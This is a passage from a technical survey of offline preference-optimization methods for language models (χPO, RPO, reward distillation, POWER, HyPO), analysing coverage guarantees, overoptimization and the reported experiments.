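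Their reply shows that a suitable class of policies exists, but a developer trains a particular neural network whose weights can represent many other policies. The main text states that $V$ can be measured and controlled directly, for example by clipping, but an appendix acknowledges that bounding $V$ may be impractical because it would mean checking all pairs of responses for each policy. Clipping the implicit reward of each response separately isn't a good alternative because it might exclude the policy the method is supposed to find.

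$V$ can become very large when responses are long. The DPO summarization model that Song and colleagues measured had an average log density ratio of about 45, so at least one of its responses had a ratio above $e^{45}$. If a χPO model reached that ratio at $\beta=0.05$, the linear term alone would add about $10^{18}$ to the response's implicit reward. The χPO loss discourages such ratios on labeled responses, and shared parameters may extend this effect to similar responses, but no term in the loss directly penalizes large ratios on unlabeled responses.

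The same paper describes a two-stage method, χ²-RLHF, that avoids the assumption. It trains an explicit reward model, whose outputs developers can easily clip, and then uses reinforcement learning to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(y)-\beta\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\eta\,\pi(y)}\right].$$

The small number $\eta$ keeps the penalty for any response below $\beta/\eta$. Like the KL penalty in RLHF, this penalty applies to every response the policy generates, so it does discourage a drift towards C. The method's guarantee has the same dependence on $\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}$ but doesn't involve $V$. However, the method requires a separate reward model and sampling during training, which DPO and χPO were meant to avoid. It also needs prompts for the second stage, but these require no labels and are cheap to collect.

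### Summarization experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with a billion parameters and 92,900 training pairs. GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries against those in the fine-tuning dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives the average win rates over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
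|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

The first row is the standard setting for DPO, where the two methods perform about equally well. χPO's advantage appears when regularization is weak or training is long. At $\beta=0.005$, DPO's summaries almost never win, while χPO's still win about half the time. During a two-pass run, DPO reached its best win rate about halfway through the first pass and then declined, whereas χPO kept improving and then leveled off. At the same $\beta$, the χPO model also stayed much closer to the reference in reverse KL.

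These results suggest that a developer who tunes DPO well would gain little from switching to χPO. The best average for χPO is 0.7 points above the best for DPO, which is less than either standard error. χPO also loses about eight points between the second and fourth passes at $\beta=0.05$, so it reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it. Comparing the methods at the same $\beta$ favors χPO because its penalty is stronger at any given value. The wide range of $\beta$ over which χPO works is better evidence for it, since choosing $\beta$ is hard in practice.

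The method in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. The researchers found that density ratios could make training unstable, so they tried replacing $z$ in the link function with $z^{1/4}$ and giving the logarithm a weight of 0.1 or 1. They chose among these options separately for different settings, and they don't describe a similar search for DPO. Their table of settings lists exponents of 1.25 and 2, which presumably are one plus the power of $z$. If so, only the two-pass run at $\beta=0.05$ used the true chi-squared link, and the other five results come from the weaker $z^{1/4}$ version.

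The weaker version allows much larger density ratios than the true link. By the same argument, its limit for rewards between 0 and 1 is $(1+1/\beta)^4$, which is about 194,000 at $\beta=0.05$, compared with 21 for the true link and 485 million for DPO. Huang and colleagues state that this version also has a single-policy guarantee, with a slower rate, but don't write out the proof. Their code caps the power of $z$ at $e^{20}$, about 485 million, which is too high to usefully bound the implicit rewards.

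The pairs don't meet the theorem's conditions either. The summaries come from a dataset published in 2020, before the Pythia models existed, so the reference model can't have written them. The experiment therefore shows that a stronger penalty on density ratios can make offline training more stable on one task, but it doesn't test whether coverage explains the improvement.

### When no single reward explains the preferences

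With general preferences, covering a minimax winner isn't enough for a guarantee, so Huang and colleagues aim for a weaker guarantee with an iterative version of χPO. This version first fits a preference model $\hat\ell(y,y')$ to the labeled pairs by least squares. The model estimates twice the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, minus one, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

The method then improves the policy over $T$ rounds of self-play. In each round, a response's reward is its estimated preference score against a response from the current policy. A regression then fits the next policy so that differences in $\phi$ predict differences in these rewards. In effect, this update maximizes the reward minus two penalties. One is for distance from the reference, measured with the same mixture of chi-squared and KL, and the other is for distance from the current policy. The method outputs one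 of the $T$ policies, chosen at random.

The regression uses $m$ additional pairs of responses sampled from the reference, which need no human labels because the preference model scores them. Unlike the χPO loss, this step therefore constrains responses that annotators never compared, provided the reference generates them often enough to appear in the sample. Whether it constrains them correctly depends on the preference model, which learned only from the labeled pairs.

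Theorem 7.2 bounds the duality gap by

$$\min_{C\ge1}\left\{\mathrm{sub}(C)+C\left(\frac{V\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\sqrt m}+\frac{\log(|\Pi||\mathcal{L}|/\delta)}{\sqrt n}\right)\right\},$$

up to constants, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of candidate preference models. The term $\mathrm{sub}(C)$ measures how much better the trained policy's strongest opponent does than its strongest opponent with a chi-squared divergence of at most $C$. If a well-covered opponent is nearly as strong as any other, a small $C$ makes both parts small.

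In this version, $V$ appears only in the term with $\sqrt m$. A developer can offset a large $V$ by generating more unlabeled pairs, which isn't possible with the original method. However, the set of policies must contain the best regularized policy for every round and every candidate preference model, which is a stronger requirement than in Theorem 3.1.

### Noisy and private labels

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) keeps χPO's link function but changes the loss to cope with two possible sources of label error. The first is corruption, where a share $\alpha$ of the labels comes from an arbitrary distribution. The second is randomized response, where people randomly flip their own labels to protect their privacy. Each person reports the true label with probability $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, people flip 38% of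 the labels.

Let the label $u_i$ be 1 if the first response won and −1 if it lost, and let $m_i$ be the χPO margin of the first response over the second. The Square χPO loss is

$$\sum_i\Big(2\sigma\big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}[m_i]\big)-1-c(\varepsilon)\,u_i\Big)^2,\qquad c(\varepsilon)=\frac{e^\varepsilon+1}{e^\varepsilon-1}.$$

Random flipping shrinks the average label by a factor of $c(\varepsilon)$, and multiplying by $c(\varepsilon)$ corrects for this. Without privacy, $c(\varepsilon)=1$ and the loss is four times the squared error of the predicted probability. Zhou and colleagues prefer this squared loss to the logarithmic loss because it is bounded, which limits the effect of any one false label. IPO also uses a squared loss, but applies it to the log-ratio gap, which has no upper limit. The clipping in χPO already bounds the logarithmic loss, at about 2.1 for $R=1$, so this advantage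 matters mainly when the reward range is large.

If corruption happens before people privatize their labels, the loss in reward is at most of order

$$\kappa\left(c(\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt\alpha\right),$$

where $\kappa$ contains $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi^*}}$ and the factor $e^{2R}$. If corruption happens afterwards, $\sqrt{\alpha}$ becomes $\sqrt{c(\varepsilon)\alpha}$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the factor $c(\varepsilon)$ is 4.1, so matching the accuracy of honest labels takes about 17 times as many pairs. More pairs don't reduce the corruption term at all.

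Weng, He and Zhou (2026) prove in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* that the same algorithm achieves smaller corruption terms, $\alpha$ instead of $\sqrt\alpha$ and $c(\varepsilon)\alpha$ instead of $\sqrt{c(\varepsilon)\alpha}$. With 1% of the labels corrupt and no privacy, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.01 before multiplying by $\kappa$. They also show that privacy alone doesn't require a squared loss. A logarithmic loss achieves a near-optimal rate if the model is trained to predict the label people report after the random flipping rather than their true preference.

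Zhou and colleagues also consider a developer who sees the true labels but must release a model that reveals little about any one training example, including its prompt and responses. Their algorithm draws a policy at random, favoring those with lower squared loss. Privacy weakens the guarantee by a factor of $1+1/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or 2.4 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, which is less than when people flip their own labels. They note that sampling policies this way isn't computationally feasible and offer the result as a benchmark for practical methods.

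All these guarantees for the Bradley-Terry setting still assume that implicit rewards differ by at most $V$. A better loss can correct for false labels on responses in the data, but it doesn't constrain responses outside the data.

Zhou and colleagues ran a small experiment on GPT2-large with 1,697 pairs of financial advice written by GPT-4o, in which the more cautious option was always chosen. They set $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.1$ and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model compare the responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model. With corruption before privatization, Square χPO won 67.0% of the comparisons and χPO won 64.2%. With corruption afterwards, the win rates were 60.0% and 59.8%. The reported standard deviations over five seeds are between 0.02 and 0.05. These can hardly be percentage points, because one of the roughly 170 test prompts changes a win rate by 0.6 points.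 If they are fractions, they equal 2 to 5 points, and neither difference between the two methods is clear.

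## Other pessimistic methods for fixed datasets

χPO treats a response as uncertain when its probability rises far above the reference model's. Other pessimistic methods look at the comparisons themselves. They consider every reward function that fits the labels reasonably well, value each policy by the function least favorable to it, and choose the policy with the highest value:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}(D)}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(y)]\Big\}.$$

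Here $\mathcal{R}(D)$ is the set of reward functions consistent with the data, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a fixed baseline policy. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so the method measures each policy's reward relative to the baseline's.

Write $V(\pi,r)$ for the expression in braces, and suppose the set contains the true reward $r^*$. For a comparison policy $\pi^*$, let $\tilde r$ be the least favorable reward in the set. Then

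$$V(\hat\pi,r^*)\;\ge\;\min_r V(\hat\pi,r)\;\ge\;\min_r V(\pi^*,r)\;=\;V(\pi^*,\tilde r).$$

The first inequality holds because $r^*$ is in the set, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value. With $v$ again standing for a policy's average true reward, it follows that

$$v(\pi^*)-v(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*,r^*)-V(\pi^*,\tilde r).$$

The right-hand side is the error of $\tilde r$ on responses from $\pi^*$ and the baseline. It doesn't include the trained policy's responses, so the data need to cover only $\pi^*$ and the baseline. This gives a single-policy guarantee without a chi-squared penalty.

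### Confidence sets

In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) define $\mathcal{R}(D)$ as the set of candidate reward functions whose log-likelihood on the labels is within a margin $\zeta$ of the highest.

In the example with A, B and C, let rewards lie between −1 and 1, let $\zeta=1$, and let the baseline write A and B equally often. When three of four labels favor A, the set includes a reward function that puts A 0.40 below B, so the max-min policy copies the baseline. When 30 of 40 labels favor A, every reward function in the set puts A at least 0.60 above B, and the policy always writes A. The policy never writes C in either case, because the set always includes a reward function that gives C a reward of −1.

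Their coverage coefficient compares errors in reward differences:

$$C_r=\sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\Delta_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\text{data}}\big[\Delta_r(y,y')^2\big]}},\qquad \Delta_r(y,y')=\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)-\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),$$

with zero as its lowest possible value. The loss in reward is at most of order $\kappa\, C_r\sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)/N}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the reward class, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\kappa$ again depends on how flat the preference curve becomes.

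If the baseline is the distribution that supplied the second response in each pair, $C_r$ can't exceed the square root of the maximum density ratio, and it can be far smaller when the reward class is restricted. If the comparison policy is the baseline, $C_r$ is zero, so the trained policy gets at least as much reward as the baseline whenever the set contains the true reward. Zhan and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows as the square root of the density ratio, so no method can avoid this dependence in the worst case.

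The denominator of $C_r$ is computed over the pairs that annotators compared, so the guarantee still applies when a model other than the reference model generated those pairs. χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model generated them.

### Linear rewards

The least favorable reward has a simple formula when rewards are linear in known features, $r_\theta(y)=\theta^\top\phi(y)$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, estimate $\hat\theta$ by maximum likelihood and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))^\top$ over the labeled pairs. Their confidence set is an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ that is longest in the directions where the compared responses differ least. The worst-case value of a policy is then

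$$\hat J(\pi)=d_\pi^\top\hat\theta-f\sqrt{d_\pi^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}d_\pi},\qquad d_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\phi(y)]-v.$$

Here $f$ sets the width of the ellipsoid, $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes the matrix invertible, and the vector $v$ serves as the baseline. The square root is large for a policy whose features lie in directions that the comparisons barely cover.

This kind of pessimism can still favor an unlabeled response. In Song and colleagues' example, three responses have features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and annotators compared only the first two. Suppose the estimated reward rises by $g$ from each response to the next, let $v$ be the first response's features, and let $\lambda$ be negligible. The worst-case values are then $0$, $g-f$ and $2(g-f)$, where $f$ is the uncertainty. If $g$ exceeds $f$, the method chooses the third response, which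 nobody labeled. If each response had its own feature instead, the third one's penalty would grow without limit as $\lambda$ approached zero.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic method's loss falls as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ pairs, multiplied by a term that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate. In a case they construct with four responses, choosing the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every $n>1$, while the pessimistic method's loss falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

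Neither method is practical for a language model. Treating each of seven billion parameters as a feature would make $\Sigma$ a matrix with about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, and the features would change during training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to implement their algorithm directly with neural networks. They see a theoretical reason for the usual penalty on moving away from the original policy, but Huang and colleagues later showed that a KL penalty is too weak to give a single-policy guarantee.

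The method of Zhan and colleagues doesn't need the matrix, but each candidate policy has its own least favorable reward, so a developer would have to solve one optimization problem inside another. They describe this step as computationally hard in general and suggest turning the constraint $r\in\mathcal{R}(D)$ into a penalty.

### Deriving DPO plus a supervised term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use such a penalty to obtain a loss almost as simple as DPO's. Let $\mathcal{L}_D(r)$ be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function on the labeled pairs. Their problem is

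$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}_D(r)\Big\}.$$

The minimization now covers all reward functions, but one that fits the labels badly has a high $\mathcal{L}_D$ and is unlikely to be the minimizer. A larger $\eta$ allows reward functions that fit less well, which makes the method more pessimistic.

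Suppose for now that we can exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the inner problem becomes the usual KL-regularized objective, whose highest value is $\beta\log Z_r$. This leaves

$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r-r(y)\big]+\mathcal{L}_D(r)\Big\}.$$

Now replace $r$ with its expression in terms of its own best policy $\pi_r$, as in the derivation of DPO. The difference $\beta\log Z_r-r(y)$ becomes $-\beta\log(\pi_r(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, and $\mathcal{L}_D$ becomes the DPO loss. Dropping a constant gives

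$$\min_\pi\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y)\big]\Big\}.$$

The second term is the loss of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses from the baseline. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO). In practice, they use the chosen responses in the dataset as the baseline.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive the same loss differently. They fit a reward function with a penalty on the highest KL-regularized value any policy could achieve under it. To make that value meaningful, they require the reward to average zero under a fixed "calibration" distribution, from which the SFT responses are then drawn. If this distribution is the reference policy, the added term is a multiple of the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, plus a constant.

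When chosen responses are the baseline, the SFT term also counteracts likelihood displacement. DPO's gradient on a pair has weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, while the SFT term raises the likelihood of the chosen response with a constant weight of $\eta\beta$. At $\eta=0.005$, the value Liu and colleagues use, the SFT term has the larger weight once the model predicts the label with more than 99.5% probability.

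### What the supervised term does to C

In the original example, where A won three of four comparisons with B, every policy that makes A five times as likely as B minimizes the DPO loss. An SFT term with a tiny weight decides between these policies. If it uses only the preferred response, A, it favors the policy with the highest probability for A, which gives C nothing. If it uses samples from the reference policy, the best minimizer maximizes

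$$0.8\log(1-c)+0.2\log c,$$

where $c$ is C's probability. The maximum is at $c=0.20$, C's share under the reference.

The max-min problem explains both results. C's reward enters the policy's advantage over the baseline with the coefficient $\pi(C)-\pi_{\text{base}}(C)$. Nothing in the data limits that reward, so unless the coefficient is zero, some reward function makes that advantage arbitrarily negative. The same reasoning applies to larger comparison graphs, where, as the weight approaches zero, the SFT term gives each connected component the total probability it has under the baseline, which removes all $k-1$ free dimensions.

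Neither version uses any information about whether C is good. Liu and colleagues illustrate RPO with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single label that prefers the first to the second. DPO can give the unlabeled third response half of the probability, while RPO always chooses the first. The first response is the best of these three, but RPO would still choose it if the third had a reward of 10.

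The choice of baseline also affects what the policy learns when the labels are unanimous. In Liu and colleagues' example, SFT on the chosen response still drives the rejected response's probability to zero. SFT on reference samples keeps the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's finite, because those samples include the rejected response. With reference probabilities of 0.45 for the chosen response, 0.45 for the rejected one and 0.1 for the third, and with $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0.005$, the best policy makes the chosen response about 445 times as likely as the rejected one.

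### The convexity objection

For the max-min problem, Liu and colleagues prove that the loss in reward is at most of order $C_r^2/\sqrt N$, with factors for the reward range and the size of the reward class. The coefficient is squared because they set $\eta$ without knowing how well the data cover the comparison policy. To extend the result to RPO, they must exchange the maximum and the minimum, which requires an assumption about the reward class. For any two reward functions in the class, there must be a third whose value in the objective is no higher than the average of the first two, whatever the policy. A convex class, which contains every weighted average of its members, satisfies this. Linear rewards, which Cen and colleagues assume in their analysis, form such a class.

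Huang and colleagues prove in their Proposition A.1 that DPO plus SFT has no single-policy guarantee without convexity. The method can fail in their earlier example with responses $a_0$ to $a_3$, where the model class contains only two policies. One is best for the true rewards, which are 1 for $a_1$ and 0 for $a_2$, and the other is best if those rewards are swapped. The policies differ only in the probabilities they give $a_1$ and $a_2$, neither of which appears in the data, so they have the same DPO loss and the same SFT loss on the chosen responses. SFT on reference samples can't distinguish them either, because the reference gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ equal probability. Whatever the weight on the SFT term, the learner can therefore choose the wrong policy, which nearly always produces $a_2$ when $\beta$ is small.

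If the class also includes the average of the two reward functions, which gives $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ a reward of 0.5 each, the learner selects it. The average function's best policy fits the labels equally well but has a lower SFT loss, because with 1,000 pairs and $\beta=0.05$ it produces $a_0$ 99.8% of the time. The average function represents ignorance about $a_1$ and $a_2$, and without it the learner has to favor one of them.

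Averaging two reward functions corresponds to taking the geometric mean of their policies and rescaling it to sum to one. Even if a network of fixed size can represent two policies, it can't generally represent their geometric mean, which is why Huang and colleagues call the convexity condition unrealistic. Liu and colleagues note that the class of Lipschitz-continuous reward functions also satisfies their assumption. A very large network might approximate such a class, but the theorem doesn't cover approximations.

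Huang and colleagues find the result surprising because reversing the sign of the SFT term gives an optimistic method for collecting new labels, and that method has guarantees without convexity. The optimistic method doesn't need convexity because it maximizes over both the policy and the reward, and the order of two maximizations can always be exchanged.

Cen and colleagues' own theorem is weaker than a single-policy guarantee for another reason. Its bound contains a term for the distance between the trained policy's average features and the calibration distribution's. They show that this term is at most $4/(\lambda_{\min}+1/N)$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how much the labeled pairs vary in the least-tested feature direction. If the pairs don't vary at all in some direction, this limit is $4N$. The theorem's bound then includes the square of $4N$ divided by $\sqrt N$, so it grows with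 the dataset.

### Experiments with the supervised term

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about seven billion parameters, each with both DPO and RPO, following the recipes for the chat models Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma. The beta model used UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts, and the gemma model used a smaller mixture of public preference datasets. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses on 150 held-out prompts for each model. The table also gives scores on MT-Bench (from 1 to 10) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (the win rate against GPT-4, corrected for length), both judged by GPT-4.

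| Model | RPO's win rate against DPO (%) | MT-Bench, RPO and DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO and DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 56.0 | 7.38 and 7.28 | 23.28 and 21.15 |
| Gemma | 54.0 | 7.92 and 7.69 | 15.51 and 15.36 |

RPO beats DPO in every comparison, but by small margins. With 150 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about four points, so neither 56% nor 54% is clearly above one half. The released Zephyr-beta model, also trained with DPO, scored 13.20% on AlpacaEval, eight points below Liu and colleagues' DPO run, so two DPO runs differ by more than RPO and DPO do. Liu and colleagues also chose $\eta$ by testing RPO on separate held-out prompts, while keeping DPO's other settings the same for both methods.

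The log-probability of the chosen responses fell steadily during DPO training and stayed notably higher with RPO. RPO's SFT term directly rewards high probability for these responses, so the result shows that the term works as intended but gives little information about the responses nobody labeled.

Cen and colleagues first tested their method on a bandit problem with ten responses and rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Over 50 runs, it came consistently closer to the best achievable value than the same procedure without the penalty. They then trained Flan-T5-XL and the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired each question's correct answer with each of three incorrect ones. They report that their method performed well against DPO and IPO on the 1,172 test questions and avoided overoptimization.

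That task is a weak test of coverage, however, because the pairs for each training question include every answer option, so the comparison graph connects all the responses that matter. The labels are also unanimous and correct, so imitating the chosen answer works very well.

### Distilling a family of reward models

An SFT term doesn't account for which rewards for C are plausible. Fisch and colleagues propose a method that can account for this by using explicit reward models. In reward distillation, the policy learns to match its implicit reward differences to those of a trained reward model. These targets are finite, so training doesn't push a ratio towards infinity, even when a pair has only one label.

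A single reward model can be wrong about unlabeled responses, so the pessimistic version of distillation uses a set of plausible reward models and optimizes for the worst case among them. This adds a forward KL penalty to the distillation loss. Another version needs no separate reward models and instead uses every implicit reward whose DPO loss is within some margin of the minimum. Huang and colleagues count this second version among the DPO plus SFT methods, so their objection applies to it too.

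In the example with A, B and C, suppose several reward models all give B a reward of 0 and A a reward of 1.10, a gap that matches the labels. The policy maximizes its worst-case gain over the reference with $\beta=1$. If one model gives C a reward of 2 and another gives it −2, the best policy leaves C's probability at 0.20. If the models give C rewards of −1 and −2, its probability falls to 0.04, and if they give it 2 and 3, its probability rises to 0.45. C's probability changes only if optimizing against each model alone would move it in the same direction, and then only by the smallest of those changes.

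This is useful if the models give C similar scores for a good reason, such as its similarity to responses that annotators compared. But models trained on the same comparisons can share an error. If they have all learned to score long answers highly, they will all give a long, wrong answer a high score, and taking the worst case over the set won't correct the error.

### Two types of reward hacking

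*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) distinguishes two types of reward hacking that arise when the data cover responses unevenly. In Type I, a poor response looks good because a few labels happened to favor it, and training makes it more likely. In Type II, a decent response looks bad by the same kind of chance, and training makes it less likely even though the initial model rightly produced it. One unlucky label can cause both, since DPO then raises the worse response's probability relative to the better one's.

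The paper's method, POWER, addresses Type I by combining a max-min objective over rewards with a weighted entropy term. Another technique, dynamic labels, addresses Type II by gradually moving each pair's label during training towards the value at which the pair would no longer change the model.

Suppose the model starts with a predicted preference of 50% for a pair whose label is 1. Let the prediction move towards the label at rate $a$ while the label moves towards the prediction at rate $\gamma$. They meet at

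$$\frac{a+0.5\,\gamma}{a+\gamma}.$$

When many pairs teach the model the same lesson, $a$ is large compared with $\gamma$. If it is nine times as large, the prediction ends at 95%. For an isolated pair with $\gamma$ nine times as large as $a$, it ends at 55%, close to where the initial model started. (This simplified calculation leaves out the rest of the objective.)

*Sail into the Headwind* contrasts dynamic labels with penalties such as KL, which keep the model near its starting point wherever it has a fair amount of probability, regardless of how well the data cover those responses. Dynamic labels are meant to keep it there only where the data are untrustworthy, which could avoid excessive pessimism. Two parameters, $\eta$ for the max-min part and $\gamma$ for the labels, balance the two types of error, and setting both to zero removes the pessimism. The right balance depends on the quality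 of the initial model relative to the preference data.

Dynamic labels can't help with a response like C, which has no label to adjust. C's probability still depends on the max-min part of the objective and on how the model generalizes from other responses.

### The cost of pessimism

The next table gives the KL-regularized objective at $\beta=1$ for the earlier example with A, B and C. The rewards of A and B are 1.10 and 0, and C takes three possible rewards, to show how much pessimism lowers the objective when C turns out to be good.

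| Policy | C's probability | C's reward is −2 | C's reward is 0 | C's reward is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, untrained | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| DPO with SFT on the preferred response | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| DPO with SFT on reference samples | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Best possible | varies | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.19 |

SFT on the preferred response is nearly the best choice if C is bad. But it also removes C when C is the best of the three responses, and the trained model then does much worse than the untrained one. SFT on reference samples improves on the reference by 0.10 however good or bad C is, because the trained model and the reference produce C equally often. The drawback is that the trained model still produces C 20% of the time, even if C is terrible.

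A worst-case criterion also doesn't account for how likely each case is. If C's reward were equally likely to be −2 or 2, giving C a probability of 0.10 would yield the highest average objective, 0.69. Neither SFT term selects this policy, because neither depends on those odds.

In a real model, SFT on the chosen responses also raises the probability of similar text, so a good response that resembles them may become more likely. Good responses of a kind the dataset lacks, such as a correct proof by an unusual method, are most at risk of losing probability. If the model already writes better answers than those in the dataset, imitating the chosen ones can make it worse. Reducing $\eta$ weakens the pressure on these good responses and on bad unlabeled responses equally.

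## Sampling from the model to constrain unlabeled responses

Pessimistic methods control how often a model writes unlabeled responses, but they use no evidence about how good those responses are. Sampling from the model during training allows two other remedies. Unlabeled samples from the current policy are enough to apply the reverse KL penalty that the DPO loss omits. Labeling those samples extends coverage to responses missing from the original pairs.

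### Adding the KL penalty back

Song and colleagues call their version of the first remedy hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). They start from an idealized procedure that discards, before training, every policy whose reverse KL exceeds $2R'/\beta$, the limit that RLHF gets from bounded rewards. DPO restricted to the remaining policies would have the same kind of guarantee as RLHF. Nobody can search through all policies in this way, so they replace the limit with a penalty:

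$$\min_\pi\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}.$$

The right weight $\lambda$ depends on $R'$, which developers don't know exactly, so they have to tune it.

Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of labeled pairs. The current policy then writes responses to prompts from the dataset, and these samples give an estimate of the gradient of the reverse KL:

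$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\;\nabla\log\pi(y)\right].$$

The code treats the log ratio as a constant, because also differentiating it would add only a term that averages to zero. The further a sampled response is above its reference probability, the more strongly the update lowers its probability.

With a tiny $\lambda$, HyPO selects the policy closest to the reference among those that minimize the DPO loss. In the example with A, B and C, that policy's probabilities are 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22. A larger $\lambda$ also pulls the ratio of A to B towards the reference, and at $\lambda=0.1$ the ratio falls from 5 to about 4.7.

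The model gives C a probability of 0.22 whether C is the best or the worst of the three responses. If C's reward is −2, 0 or 2, the KL-regularized objective is 0.20, 0.63 or 1.07, almost the same as for DPO with an SFT term on reference samples. The reverse KL penalty and the SFT term's forward KL penalty differ more on rare responses. When training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 0.1, the reverse KL is 1.06 nats and the forward KL is only 0.11.

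### What HyPO achieves

Song and colleagues trained Pythia models for one epoch on the Reddit summarization data with three random seeds and used GPT-4 as the judge. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

| Model size | Method | Win rate (%) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2 (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4 (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4 (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
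| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5 (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

HyPO's summaries won more often than DPO's at both model sizes, though the smaller model's gain is only about twice its standard error with three seeds. The larger HyPO model moved further from its reference than the smaller DPO model and still wrote better summaries, so reverse KL is a poor guide to quality across models. HyPO also drifted less than DPO over five passes through the data.

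A reverse KL of 27 nats still implies an $L_1$ coverage coefficient of at least $6\times10^{11}$, which is too large for a useful worst-case guarantee.

For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

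HyPO needs no reward model or value network, but its win rate on summaries was below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that an explicit reward function may generalize better, which would be an advantage that a KL penalty can't provide.

### Labeling the policy's own responses

Someone has to judge C to find out whether it is good. Suppose annotators compare pairs of responses written by the HyPO policy. Out of 100 pairs, about 28 compare C with A and 6 compare it with B. If C is as good as B, the 28 comparisons with A alone estimate the difference in reward between C and A with a standard error of 0.43. An error of that size changes C's odds against A by a factor of about 1.5 at $\beta=1$ and about 77 at $\beta=0.1$, so many more labels would be necessary at the smaller $\beta$.

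This kind of sampling corrects overrated responses more easily than underrated ones. If the policy writes C too often, C appears in many pairs and annotators keep rejecting it. But if C is a good response whose probability has fallen to 0.001, only about one pair in 500 compares it with A or B, and training may never raise its probability again. Correction is also slow when the policy has almost collapsed onto a single response. If C has a probability of 0.994, almost 99% of pairs compare C with itself, which provides no information.

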